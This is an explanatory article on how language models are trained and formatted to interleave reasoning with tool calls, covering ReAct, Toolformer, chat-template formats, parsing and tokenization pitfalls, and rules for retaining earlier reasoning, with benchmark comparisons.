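# Training language models to interleave reasoning with tool calls

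## What it means to interleave reasoning with tool calls

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers connect such models to tools, which are outside programs such as search engines, calculators and code interpreters. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer. When a model interleaves reasoning with tool calls, it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result, and uses it to reason further, repeating these steps until it can answer. The first systems to do this followed examples in a prompt, but developers now train the leading models to do it.

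### How a model calls a tool

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be one token, and a rare word several. The model takes a sequence of tokens, called its context, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The context therefore holds the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. The probabilities depend only on the context and the model's weights, which are numbers set during training.

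This leaves gaps. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train models after the initial phase, illustrates them with two requests. One user asks who the president is today. The weights contain nothing later than the training data, so the model may well get this wrong, though a single search would give the answer. Another user wants all the research papers in a downloads folder moved and renamed by date. The model cannot even attempt this with its weights alone, because the task requires changing files and a model only produces text.

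A tool call avoids both problems. The developer lists the available tools in the context, with the arguments each one takes. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a structured format that outside software can recognise. The model cannot run the tool itself, because its "only power is emitting tokens" (Lambert, *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*). A separate program, the orchestrator, finds the request in the model's output, runs the search or the code, and adds the result, called the observation, to the context as more tokens. The model then continues, and its next token depends on the observation as well as everything else in the context. The loop stops when the model writes a response that contains no call.

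OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, follows a weather query through this loop. The application sends the model the original question, the tool's definition, the model's own call and the tool's output (25 degrees) together. The model then writes that it is 25°C in Paris. It has to read its own earlier call in the context, just as it reads the result.

### A question that takes two searches

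*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a model demonstrations to imitate, all written by hand. One of them uses the question "Which documentary is about Finnish rock groups, 'Adam Clayton Powell' or 'The Saimaa ..." The tool is a simple Wikipedia search. If a page's title exactly matches the query, the tool returns the page's first five sentences. Otherwise, it returns a list of similar titles.

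A model answering the question first reasons that it needs to look up the titles (r1), and searches for "Adam Clayton Powell" (a1). No page has exactly that title, so the tool returns a list of similar entries: several people, a state office building, a street in Manhattan and "Adam Clayton Powell (film)" (o1). The model reasons that a documentary is a film, so the last entry must be the right one (r2), and searches for the longer title (a2). The tool returns a description of a 1989 American documentary about an African-American politician (o2). Without looking up "The Saimaa Gesture", the model concludes that it must be the answer, because the other film is not about Finnish rock groups (r3).

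A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the final answer. It can be written as (r1, a1, o1, r2, a2, o2, ...), where r is reasoning, a is an action and o is an observation. The model writes the reasoning (its chain of thought) and the actions (its chain of action), and the tool supplies the observations.

The second query includes the word "film" in brackets, which came from o1 and appears nowhere in the question. A model that had learned Wikipedia's naming conventions might have guessed it, but could not have confirmed it without the search. Many two-search questions lack this dependence. Another demonstration asks which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. Both queries appear in the question, so a model could plan them together before making any call. Interleaving helps most when an observation changes what the model should do next.

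Interleaved reasoning, then, is reasoning that resumes after each observation, before the next call or the answer. Leaving out some of the r's gives the alternatives:

| Pattern | Trajectory for two calls |
|---|---|
| Interleaved reasoning | r1, a1, o1, r2, a2, o2, r3, answer |
| All reasoning before the first call | r1, a1, o1, a2, o2, answer |
| Calls without reasoning | a1, o1, a2, o2, answer |
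| Reasoning without tools | r1, answer |

Some products offer a choice between these. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks how much revenue 150 units at $50 each would bring in and how that compares with average monthly revenue. With interleaving switched off, Claude reasons once, at the start. It then calls a calculator, which returns 7,500, and a database, which returns 5,200, and answers that the total is 44% above average, with no new reasoning after either result. This works because the opening plan covered both calls and neither result was a surprise. If the database had returned an error or a yearly figure, the model would have had to handle it while writing the next call or the answer. Anthropic makes a similar contrast in describing its "think" tool, which lets Claude stop partway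 through a response and check whether it has the information it needs. It recommends the tool for long chains of calls, where the user's request does not contain everything the answer depends on.

Some methods deliberately plan ahead. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), contrasts interleaved methods with decoupled ones such as ReWOO, a prompting method that reduces overhead by separating planning from execution instead of going back and forth between them. But because the plan is fixed in advance, it cannot use what the first search finds.

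### Why write the reasoning down?

A model can still compute when it writes no reasoning text. Yao and colleagues created a baseline without reasoning by deleting the thoughts from their demonstrations. For the Finnish question, the same two searches still lead to the same answer. A network can in principle get from o1 directly to a2 while predicting the tokens of a2.

ReAct describes an agent that at step t has a context c_t = (o1, a1, ..., o_t) of past observations and actions, where the first observation is the task itself. The agent must choose its next action from a set A. ReAct argues that when the right action follows from the context only through a long computation, the agent tends to miss it. The method therefore enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action drawn from L is a thought. It has no effect on the outside world and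 returns no observation. It is only added to the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), and later calls can build on the written conclusion.

Some thoughts in the demonstrations break a goal into parts or pull the relevant fact out of a long observation. Others track progress or propose a new query after a failed search. Not every call needs a thought. Yao and colleagues put one before each action for question answering, but for a text game set in a simulated household, where a task can take more than 50 steps, they wrote only occasional thoughts into the demonstrations and let the model decide where to place its own. In *ReAct*, a shorter account for general readers, Yao and Cao (2022) sum up the two directions of influence between reasoning and acting as "reason to act" and "act to reason".

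Whether the written thoughts improve the tool calls is a disputed empirical question. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to the similarity between the demonstrations and the test problems. The original set-up also somewhat favoured reasoning, because Yao and colleagues chose a search tool much weaker than the retrieval systems of the day, partly to force the model to retrieve through explicit reasoning.

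### From ReAct to o3

Before ReAct, research on reasoning and research on acting were mostly separate. Chain-of-thought prompting, which became popular in 2022, showed that a large model does better on arithmetic and commonsense problems if the prompt leads it to write out intermediate steps. But the model reasons from memory, so one invented fact early on can spoil everything after it. WebGPT, a 2021 system from OpenAI, learned to browse the web for evidence from human demonstrations and feedback, but without explicit reasoning between its steps. ReAct, which appeared in October 2022, put thoughts and actions into a single stream of text. It was mainly a prompting method, in which Google's PaLM-540B imitated one to six worked examples in its context while its weights stayed frozen.

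A few months later, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that did change the weights. In *Toolformer*, they wanted a model to learn tool calls without large amounts of human annotation. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a handful of examples for each tool and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. They then ran the calls and kept only those that made the following text easier to predict, using the rule L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. Here L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the next stretch of text when it has both the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. This filter measures how much a call helps prediction, which usually but not always matches how useful the call is. A question about the length of the Nile scores well when placed just before the words "6,853 kilometers".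 A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" also scores well on a page with a headline about catching the fast train to success, but it is less useful.

Schick and colleagues then trained the model on the surviving text. In use, the model generates text until it writes the symbol that announces a result. Software then interrupts it, runs the call, inserts the result and lets it continue. Present-day tool use works the same way, but Toolformer could hardly chain actions together. Schick and colleagues allowed one call per input so that the model would not get stuck calling tools forever, and because they had sampled the training calls independently, the data contained no example of one tool's output feeding another. Toolformer therefore could not get today's date from the calendar and then put it into a question for the question-answering tool, which is the sensible way to handle questions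 about facts that change over time. It also could not reword a failed search.

Toolformer's results illustrate how to separate the sources of a gain. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the original GPT-J scored 7.5. The trained model scored 14.8 with its tool calls disabled and 40.4 with them enabled. Most of the improvement came from the calculator, and a smaller part came from the training itself. The model did not reason between calls, so none of the gain came from that. A system that interleaves reasoning with tool calls can gain from the tools, the training, and the reasoning between calls, and a comparison that changes two of these together cannot separate their effects.

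Reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering, combined these elements. In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and o4-mini, and reported that it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models how to use tools and to reason about when to use them. They could search the web, look at the results and search again if necessary. According to the system card, OpenAI's safety document for the two models, the tool calls take place within the chain of thought. Lambert describes o3's tool use as ReAct's idea scaled up with reinforcement learning. OpenAI has since retired o3 from ChatGPT, and practice has advanced considerably. In training Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, a single attempt at a task could involve thousands of tool calls, by Lambert's account, and the average number of steps rose as the developers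 used more computation for reinforcement learning.

### Prompted workflows and trained agents

*Agent Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, March 2025) distinguishes agentic workflows from agent models. In an agentic workflow, such as ReAct, prompts and scripts manage the alternation between thought and action, and the paper calls the resulting behaviour "passive". An agent model has learned the alternation in training and "actively" decides when and how to act. The paper compares this to the earlier shift from chain-of-thought prompting, which elicited reasoning from models that had not been trained for it, to reasoning models, which learned to reason this way in training. On this view, agent models do the same for chains of action.

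Calling the prompted systems "passive" is a little unfair. ReAct's model chose its own queries, and in the household game it also chose when to think. Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that in a workflow built around a reasoning model, the model's own behaviour also triggers actions. They still distinguish agent models by their training. An agent model is trained end to end with task completion as the objective, so its calls reflect what tended to happen after such calls during training. When it runs, it has only the context so far as input, like a prompted model, so one transcript may not show which kind of system produced it. A better check is to delete the demonstrations and the script and see how much of the behaviour remains.

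Two kinds of training can teach a model to interleave reasoning with tool calls, and AutoCoA, the method Zhang and colleagues built, uses both. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example trajectories and adjust the model's weights so that it gives higher probability to the tokens in them. Lambert credits this imitation with teaching the model the basics of how to format a call and which tool to choose. Hu and colleagues write that fixed examples give the model little practice in exploring or recovering from errors.

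In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, called rollouts. A checker scores each one, often only at the end, and training then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Developers often begin with some supervised fine-tuning, because a model that cannot write a valid tool call will rarely complete a rollout worth rewarding.

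## How the sequences are formatted

The format of a valid tool call differs from model to model. Developers choose markers to separate the instructions, reasoning, calls and observations, then train the model on text in that format. The trained model depends on that format. For example, OpenAI warns that its open-weight gpt-oss models will not work correctly without harmony, the format it trained them on.

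### From a list of messages to one stream

Applications usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) lists four roles in current interfaces: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's requests, assistant for the model's output, and tool for observations. A small program called the chat template joins these messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads. It puts a marker before each message to show its role and another after it. These markers are usually special tokens, single vocabulary entries that the tokenizer keeps separate from ordinary text.

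The table below shows the Finnish film question in full. Its layout follows a template from *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The calls are in JSON, a common notation for structured data.

| Piece of the stream, in order | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Marker for the system role | Template |
| Instructions, and a description of a tool named "search" that takes one argument, "query" | Developer |
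| End marker, then marker for the user role | Template |
| The question about Finnish rock groups | User |
| End marker, then marker for the assistant role | Template |
| r1, between think tags: I should look up both titles, starting with Adam Clayton Powell. | Model |
| a1: {"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Adam Clayton Powell"}} | Model |
| End-of-turn token | Model |
| Opening tool-response tag | Template |
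| o1: No exact match. Similar titles include Adam Clayton Powell (film). | Search tool |
| Closing tool-response tag, then marker for the assistant role | Template |
| r2, between think tags: A documentary is a film, so I need the last entry. | Model |
| a2: {"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Adam Clayton Powell (film)"}} | Model |
| End-of-turn token | Model |
| Opening tool-response tag | Template |
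| o2: A 1989 American documentary about an African-American politician. | Search tool |
| Closing tool-response tag, then marker for the assistant role | Template |
| r3, between think tags: That film is not about rock groups, so it must be the other one. | Model |
| The Saimaa Gesture | Model |
| End-of-turn token | Model |

When the model generates the end-of-turn token, the server stops sampling. In this layout the same token ends both calls and answers, so the orchestrator has to check the turn's text for a call. After a call, the template adds the observation and a new assistant marker, and then generation resumes. The model can use r1 when writing r2 only if both the application and the template have kept r1 in the context.

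A message's role does not reliably show who wrote it. Liu and colleagues, for example, show a layout with the tool-response tags inside a user turn, although no user wrote the observation. The order of the parts can also vary. Tool descriptions normally come first, but Peleg Pelc and colleagues also diagram a version of the ReAct loop in which software looks up tools relevant to the question and lists them in the last message, after all the observations. Developers usually leave observations out of the training objective, and since role and order don't reliably identify them, training software needs its own record of which tokens the model generated.

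### AutoCoA's loop, step by step

AutoCoA, the agent model that Zhang and colleagues trained, uses three tokens to switch between activities: think, action and answer. The developer sets a maximum number of calls T and a maximum context length N. The loop then works like this:

1. The software puts the task into the context. It sets t, the number of calls so far, to zero and n to the number of tokens in the task.
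2. While t < T, n < N and the context contains no answer token, the model generates the next token.
3. After a think token, the model writes reasoning until it reaches an action or answer token.
4. After an action token, the software adds one to t. The model names a type of action, which the software matches to a tool, and then writes the parameters, such as a search query. The software runs the tool, appends the observation and goes back to step 2.
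5. After an answer token, the model writes its answer and the loop ends.
6. If the loop reaches T or N first, the software appends an answer token itself, and the model has to answer from whatever is in the context.

Forcing an answer when the calls reach the limit T prevents the model from reasoning about the last result. Suppose T is 2 for the Finnish question. After the second search, t equals 2, so the loop ends and the software writes an answer token directly after o2. The model cannot write r3, so it has to work out that the remaining film is the right one while producing the answer. With T at 1, it would have to answer from a list of similar titles. With T at 3, it can reason about o2 first. A model that needs k calls therefore needs a limit of at least k + 1 to reason about the last result.

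Step 4 also lets the model write another action token immediately after an observation, so the format allows interleaved reasoning but doesn't enforce it. Whether the model reasons between tool calls depends on its training. Observations count towards N, so one long web page can use up the room for later reasoning. The pseudocode checks N only at step 2, so a long stretch of reasoning in step 3 can exceed the limit before the next check.

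*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop with search as the only tool, so the model doesn't need to name the tool it is calling. The model writes its reasoning between think tags and its query between search tags. It generates until it produces a closing search tag, a closing answer tag or the end-of-sequence token. After a search, the software inserts the results between information tags and the model continues.

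If the model stops without a search or an answer, Search-R1's software appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The model then continues from a first-person remark that it did not write, and the failed attempt counts against its budget of actions. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode has no such branch for malformed calls. When the budget runs out, Search-R1 returns the sequence as it stands, even if it ends with search results, rather than forcing an answer. Search-R1's prompt also instructs the model to reason first every time it receives new information, so some of the interleaving comes from the prompt.

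### Channels, blocks and a dedicated token

In the harmony format, every message has a header and content. The header gives the role and, for the model's own messages, one of three channels. Reasoning goes in the analysis channel, responses for the user go in the final channel, and function calls go in the commentary channel. The commentary channel also carries preambles, which are short notes telling the user what the model is about to do. OpenAI's example places the list of valid channels and the reasoning level ("high") in the system message. A separate developer message holds the instructions and the tool definitions, which are written in a syntax like TypeScript's.

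To call a function, the model names it as the recipient in the message header. vllm-mlx's *harmony render*, the documentation for software that prepares these prompts, shows the result coming back as a message from the function to the assistant, again on the commentary channel. The Finnish example would begin with r1 as an analysis message, followed by a1 as a commentary message to the search tool and o1 as a commentary message from it. Modal, a cloud-computing company, lists the special tokens, which include one for a tool call and another for a completed response. The software can therefore use the final token to determine whether to run a tool, which it cannot do with the layout in the table above.

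Developers who use Claude never handle such tokens, because Anthropic's interface returns a list of typed blocks. In an example from the current documentation, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a question about the weather in Paris produces a thinking block, which holds the reasoning and a signature, and a tool-use block, which holds an identifier, the tool's name and its input. The developer runs the tool and sends everything back, adding a user message with the result in a tool-result block that repeats the identifier. According to Anthropic's tutorial *Extended Thinking with Tool Use* (Albert, 2025), the signature ties the thinking block to the conversation so far.

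The block format limits how developers can control reasoning around tool calls. Anthropic treats a whole loop of calls and results as one assistant turn, and developers must not change the thinking settings in the middle of it. Some Claude models let developers force a tool call, but they then skip the thinking block and start with the call. Opus 5.5 and several other recent models return an error if a request forces a call.

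DeepSeek changed its format because of a problem with JSON. JSON uses quotation marks to begin and end a piece of text, so any quotation mark inside the text needs a backslash in front of it. If a model searches for the exact phrase "The Saimaa Gesture" and leaves out the backslashes, the parser treats the first inner quotation mark as the end of the query and fails on the rest. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a commentary from a company that hosts open models, calls this a common failure when the whole JSON call sits inside a string. Every quotation mark may then need escaping twice. A model has far more chances to make this mistake when it rewrites a source file, which can have hundreds of quotation marks spread over most of its lines, than when it writes a search query.

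*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) introduced a format based on XML, which marks the beginning and end of each element with a tag. Every tag contains a special token named DSML. Each parameter has a label that marks whether it is a string. The model writes strings without escaping and uses JSON only for numbers, true-or-false values, lists and objects. Without the label, 1989 could be either a number or a string. DeepSeek-AI reports that the format reduced escaping failures and tool-call errors in its experiments.

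### Lost calls and lost reasoning

DeepSeek-V4's system prompt strictly requires the model, in thinking mode, to finish all its reasoning before it makes a call. The way servers process responses gives a good reason for this rule. vLLM's *Interleaved Thinking*, documentation for a widely used program that runs open models, shows a start command for the MiniMax-M2 model that selects one parser to extract the reasoning and another to extract the calls. If the reasoning parser takes everything up to the closing think tag, it also takes any call the model wrote before that tag. The call parser then finds nothing, so no tool runs. The orchestrator may even treat the model as finished, because the parsed turn contains no call.

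A tool call that one system can't parse may be valid in another. In *DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes calls in the middle of a continuous stream of reasoning. The software detects a pair of tool-call tags, runs the JSON call between them and inserts the result into the stream. Moving a model between systems with different formats without changing the parser could break its tool use, even if it still chose the same tools and queries.

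Reasoning can also be lost between calls. vLLM returns it in a separate field from the calls, and the application has to copy that field into its next request. An application written for models without reasoning would probably copy only the calls. It would keep running, but the model would begin r2 without r1, and a developer who looked only at the final answers might blame the model. Anthropic's interface exposes some of these mistakes by returning an error if the application has rebuilt the assistant's message or filtered out certain thinking blocks.

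Published templates can contain mistakes too. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a Hugging Face discussion about the larger gpt-oss model, lists several differences between the model's template and OpenAI's guide to the harmony format, mostly in tool calling. For example, the template omitted a marker for the type of a call's arguments. OpenAI recommends using its own library to write and read the format, so that every application handles it the same way.

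### The same history in two layouts

The layout matters because models handle some reasonable layouts better than others. Liu and colleagues tested two layouts. The native layout passes the history to the model's own template as separate messages, as in the table above. The packed layout puts the whole history, including the model's earlier reasoning, its calls and the tool results, into a single user message as a record of the dialogue. Some earlier research on training models to call tools used the packed layout.

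Models using the native layout scored about 6 to 8 points higher on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a common benchmark for function calling. The paper names three models for this comparison, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although its chart caption mentions two. Each score is an average over three random seeds. Changing the seed alone moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3 points, so noise is unlikely to explain a 6 to 8 point gap that appears in every model. The gap is also large relative to these models' scores. In a later experiment with the native layout, Qwen3-4B scored only 22.7 before any further training.

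Both layouts contain the same information. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in formatting and tokenization, but did not test the two separately. A plausible reason is that these models learned to continue their own earlier turns, but the packed layout makes those turns look like text a user pasted in. The models are small and all come from one family, so it is hard to say how large the gap would be for a leading model of late 2026.

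This result makes methods harder to compare. If one team packs the history and another uses the native template, a difference of several points between their systems may come from the format rather than from training or reasoning between calls. The wording of the system prompt can have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues added a few instructions about multi-turn tasks to BFCL's default prompt, Qwen3-4B gained at least as much as researchers typically credit to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI recommends running agent frameworks without thinking if they pass tool results to the model as user messages, because DeepSeek-V4 may not treat these messages as tool use, and its rules for keeping earlier reasoning would then not apply.

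### The same text in different tokens

The tokens in a trajectory can also change between generation and training, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a paper about a framework for training agents, uses the word "having" as an example. A model may generate it as "h" and "aving", while the tokenizer may split the finished word into "hav" and "ing". A reinforcement learning trainer that receives only the text and tokenizes it again will then adjust the probabilities of "hav" and "ing", which the model did not choose. Agents are prone to this mismatch because, as *Polar* (2026) points out, the interfaces they use may return text or JSON without the token IDs, the numbers that identify the tokens.

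Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often decoding and re-encoding a response changes its tokens. They tested 2,048 responses from each of four models in each of three settings, all arithmetic or mathematical word problems. The highest rate was 5.2% of responses, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on word problems. The changes affected at most 0.08% of the tokens in any setting.

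Dong and Qin also split tokens deliberately to test how sensitive training is to it. Splitting about one token in 25 changed a single training update roughly half as much as replacing the whole batch of data would have. That is surprisingly large given that the text stays identical, but one in 25 is about fifty times the highest rate they found in ordinary re-encoding. The effect on final accuracy is less clear. They trained pairs of models on fixed rollouts, one on the original tokens and one with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens did better in 14 of 18 pairs, but its average lead of 1.6 points had a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

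Tool calls probably cause more trouble than words like "having", because the orchestrator can change their text. It turns the model's call into a data object, then writes that object back out as text for the next request, and in doing so it may add a space after a colon or reorder the arguments. Dong and Qin constructed nine examples of this kind of rewriting, and the text changed in all nine. Reapplying the chat template preserved the text in two of six examples. They built these cases by hand, so the counts don't measure how often real systems make such changes. When they do, the trainer is working on what *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper about another training system, calls "a trajectory that never occurred". Removing old reasoning between calls creates the same mismatch.

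The usual solution is to keep the original token IDs throughout. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores the IDs of everything the model generates and tokenizes only what is new, such as an observation. In the system behind *Miles v0.1*, the agent exchanges ordinary messages, but the server decides how to turn them into tokens. *Agent Lightning v1.0* discusses putting the original tokens back into the later prompt when a system has already re-encoded the history. The record is accurate only if the software does this before the model continues. Otherwise, the record shows the model responding to "h" and "aving" when it had read "hav" and "ing".

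## Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning

Each time a tool returns a result, software has to build a new prompt for the model to continue from. The prompt nearly always includes the earlier calls and results, because without them the model would have no record of what it had already tried. The software may leave out the model's earlier reasoning, even if it has recorded every token. Including that reasoning in the new prompt is called reasoning retention.

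Some reasoning can be deleted with little loss. In the Finnish film question, the model reasons that a documentary is a film (r2) and then searches for "Adam Clayton Powell (film)" (a2). Without r2, the search still shows what the model decided. It is harder to replace the last piece of reasoning, r3, in which the model rules out the first film and concludes that the answer must be *The Saimaa Gesture*. Without r3, the context still contains the model's answer but doesn't show that the model reached it by elimination. If the user then asks who directed the film, the model would have to infer from the context that it had never looked the film up.

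### Two ways to update the history

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on its M2 models, writes the choice as two formulas. H_t is the history at step t, and ⊕ means adding a message to the end. With retention, the update is:

H_{t+1} = H_t ⊕ [assistant(r_t, a_t)] ⊕ [tool(o_t)]

Without retention, r_t disappears:

H_{t+1} = H_t ⊕ [assistant(a_t)] ⊕ [tool(o_t)]

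Whether its reasoning is later kept or discarded, the model writes the reasoning r_t before the tool call a_t, so the reasoning can improve that call. Discarding it only affects later steps. MiniMax argues that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out its constraints and partial conclusions again at every step, and gradually loses track of the task.

Keeping earlier reasoning makes the context grow faster. For example, if each step has 400 tokens of reasoning, a 50-token call and an 800-token result, the context grows by 1,250 tokens per step when the reasoning is kept and by 850 when it is discarded.

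| Completed calls | Context with reasoning kept | Context with reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,250 | 5,250 |
| 20 | 26,000 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 126,000 | 86,000 |

A model with a 128,000-token context limit could make about 100 tool calls if it kept its earlier reasoning and about 150 if it discarded it. The saving depends on how much of the context is reasoning. If each tool result were a 5,000-token web page, discarding the reasoning would shorten each step by only about 7%.

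Discarding earlier reasoning shortens the context, but it can also make the model write more. If the model needs 300 tokens to work out where it was before each call after the first, 20 calls require 5,700 tokens beyond the original 8,000 tokens of reasoning, or 13,700 in total. If it repeated all its earlier reasoning at every step, it would write 400 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20) = 84,000 tokens. A real model would probably fall between these totals, repeating some of its earlier reasoning and losing the rest.

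A model can't keep all its earlier reasoning forever, because the context eventually fills up. When MiniMax tested its later M2.7 model on web-search benchmarks, its software removed all the model's replies and all the tool results once they used more than 30% of the maximum context. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that over 20% of test cases in its search evaluation exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. A method for managing the context in such cases raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 51.4 to 67.6.

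### DeepSeek's three rules

DeepSeek has twice changed its rule for keeping earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model from January 2025, discarded earlier reasoning as soon as the next round of messages arrived. That is reasonable in a chat, where the next question often has little to do with how the model worked out the last answer. In tool use, however, the next message is usually the result of a call the model made, and R1's rule would discard the reasoning behind that call as soon as the result arrived.

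When DeepSeek tried R1's rule with tool calls, the model reasoned through the entire problem again for each call. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore keeps its reasoning while only tool messages arrive and discards it when the user sends a new message, though the tool calls and results stay in the context. DeepSeek describes the waste under the old rule as significant but gives no token counts.

Under V3.2's rule, the model answering the film question has r1 and r2 available when it writes r3. If the user then asks about the director, the software deletes all three. This deletion requires extra computation because servers save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it if the next prompt begins with the same tokens. Once r1 is gone, the server has to reprocess the remaining text that came after it.

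Users often add requests in the middle of long tasks. For example, a programmer might ask an agent that has just edited some files to update the tests as well. V3.2 would lose all its reasoning about the edits at that point and have to reconstruct it from the calls and results. *DeepSeek-V4* changes this rule. When tools are in use, V4 keeps all its reasoning for the whole conversation, including across user messages. In ordinary chat, it still discards earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives, because DeepSeek sees little benefit in keeping it.

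| Rule | When a tool result arrives | When the user sends a new message |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Discards reasoning | Discards reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Keeps reasoning | Discards reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V4, with tools | Keeps reasoning | Keeps reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V4, ordinary chat | Does not arise | Discards reasoning |

V4 can do this because it accepts up to a million tokens and handles long contexts more efficiently than V3.2. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs about a tenth of the memory that V3.2 would need to store its processed context.

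### When a tool result looks like a user message

In both V3.2 and V4, whether earlier reasoning is kept depends on message roles. Some agent frameworks, including Roo Code and Terminus, send tool results as user messages. V3.2 handles each of these results as a new user request, so the model's earlier reasoning is deleted whenever a result arrives, as under R1's rule. With V4, the software may treat the whole exchange as ordinary chat, which has the same effect. DeepSeek therefore advises against using thinking mode in these frameworks. In its own tests with MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools, it put results in messages with the tool role.

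The effect of discarding earlier reasoning is hard to measure from DeepSeek's results. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, V3.2 scored 46.4 with thinking in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding framework, and 39.3 without thinking in Terminus. The 7.1-point gap could come from either the framework or the thinking, since both differed between the runs.

On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix reported problems in real software, V3.2 scored between 72 and 74 in every setting DeepSeek tried, including Claude Code, Roo Code and a run without thinking. If the Roo Code run used thinking, losing the earlier reasoning barely lowered V3.2's score on this benchmark.

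### How applications return the reasoning

An application that stores the history itself has to send the reasoning back with each request, sometimes without being able to read it. OpenAI, for example, does not show developers its models' raw reasoning. Developers can leave each response on OpenAI's servers and refer to it by an identifier in the next request. If a developer turns storage off, OpenAI encrypts the reasoning it returns, and the application sends it back with the rest of the history. Anthropic's signatures instead let its interface verify that Claude generated the thinking blocks an application sends back.

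OpenAI also lets developers choose how much reasoning to put back into the context. The "current_turn" setting keeps reasoning from the current turn, which can include many tool calls, but drops reasoning from earlier turns. The "all_turns" setting keeps reasoning from both. The first resembles V3.2's rule, and the second resembles V4's rule for conversations with tools. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 default to "current_turn", while the GPT-5.6 family defaults to "all_turns".

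Even "all_turns" doesn't guarantee that earlier reasoning is kept. It cannot restore reasoning that the application failed to send back, and a model can only reuse reasoning from its own family. If a developer switches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 during a task, OpenAI's interface silently omits the older model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, from GPT-6.2 onwards the interface also drops reasoning after the application edits earlier parts of the conversation, such as an old tool call. OpenAI warns that answers may then get worse, and that the model may use more tokens repeating earlier work. Shortening old tool calls to save tokens could therefore increase total token use.

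In November, a week after releasing M2, MiniMax (2025) reported that users' applications often accidentally dropped the model's reasoning from earlier rounds, which significantly reduced its performance. MiniMax mainly blamed Chat Completions, a widely used OpenAI interface that could not pass reasoning back to the model. Anthropic's interface could, but many applications that used it still left the reasoning out.

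MiniMax added a separate reasoning field to its version of OpenAI's interface and helped several companies, including OpenRouter and Ollama, return the reasoning correctly. It also recommended its own paid service, so it had some commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem. OpenAI has since moved tool use away from Chat Completions too. GPT-6.2 still works there but can call tools only through the newer Responses interface, which can carry reasoning between requests.

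### What retention does to scores

MiniMax supported its warning with results from five benchmarks. It ran M2 with and without its earlier reasoning:

| Benchmark | Task | Discarded | Kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 |
| xBench | Answer questions through web search | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need various tools | 67.9 | 75.7 | 7.8 |
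| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 31.4 | 44.0 | 12.6 |
| Tau^2 | Help a simulated customer within set rules | 64 | 87 | 23 |

Retention raised every score, but MiniMax published no margins of error, and some of the gains are less certain than others. The 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is only 11 of 500 tasks. If MiniMax used the 103-question version of GAIA that it uses elsewhere, the gain there is about eight questions, which could easily be partly luck. The BrowseComp gain is more convincing because it is large and the benchmark has over a thousand questions.

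The 23-point difference on Tau^2 is the most striking result, but it may reflect only one category of the benchmark. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists the same scores for M2 as MiniMax does on SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp, but on Tau^2 it gives M2 76.9, averaged over the categories, where MiniMax gives 87. Scores can vary widely between categories, and V3.2's own range from 63.8 on airline tasks to 96.2 on telecom tasks. If MiniMax's 87 does come from a single category, the difference on the whole benchmark might be much smaller, or larger.

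MiniMax's two accounts also differ on where retention helps most. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes particularly large gains in deep search and software engineering but gives no scores. In the November 2025 figures, software engineering has the smallest gain. The later report may refer to a different model or benchmark, but the published numbers support only the claim about search.

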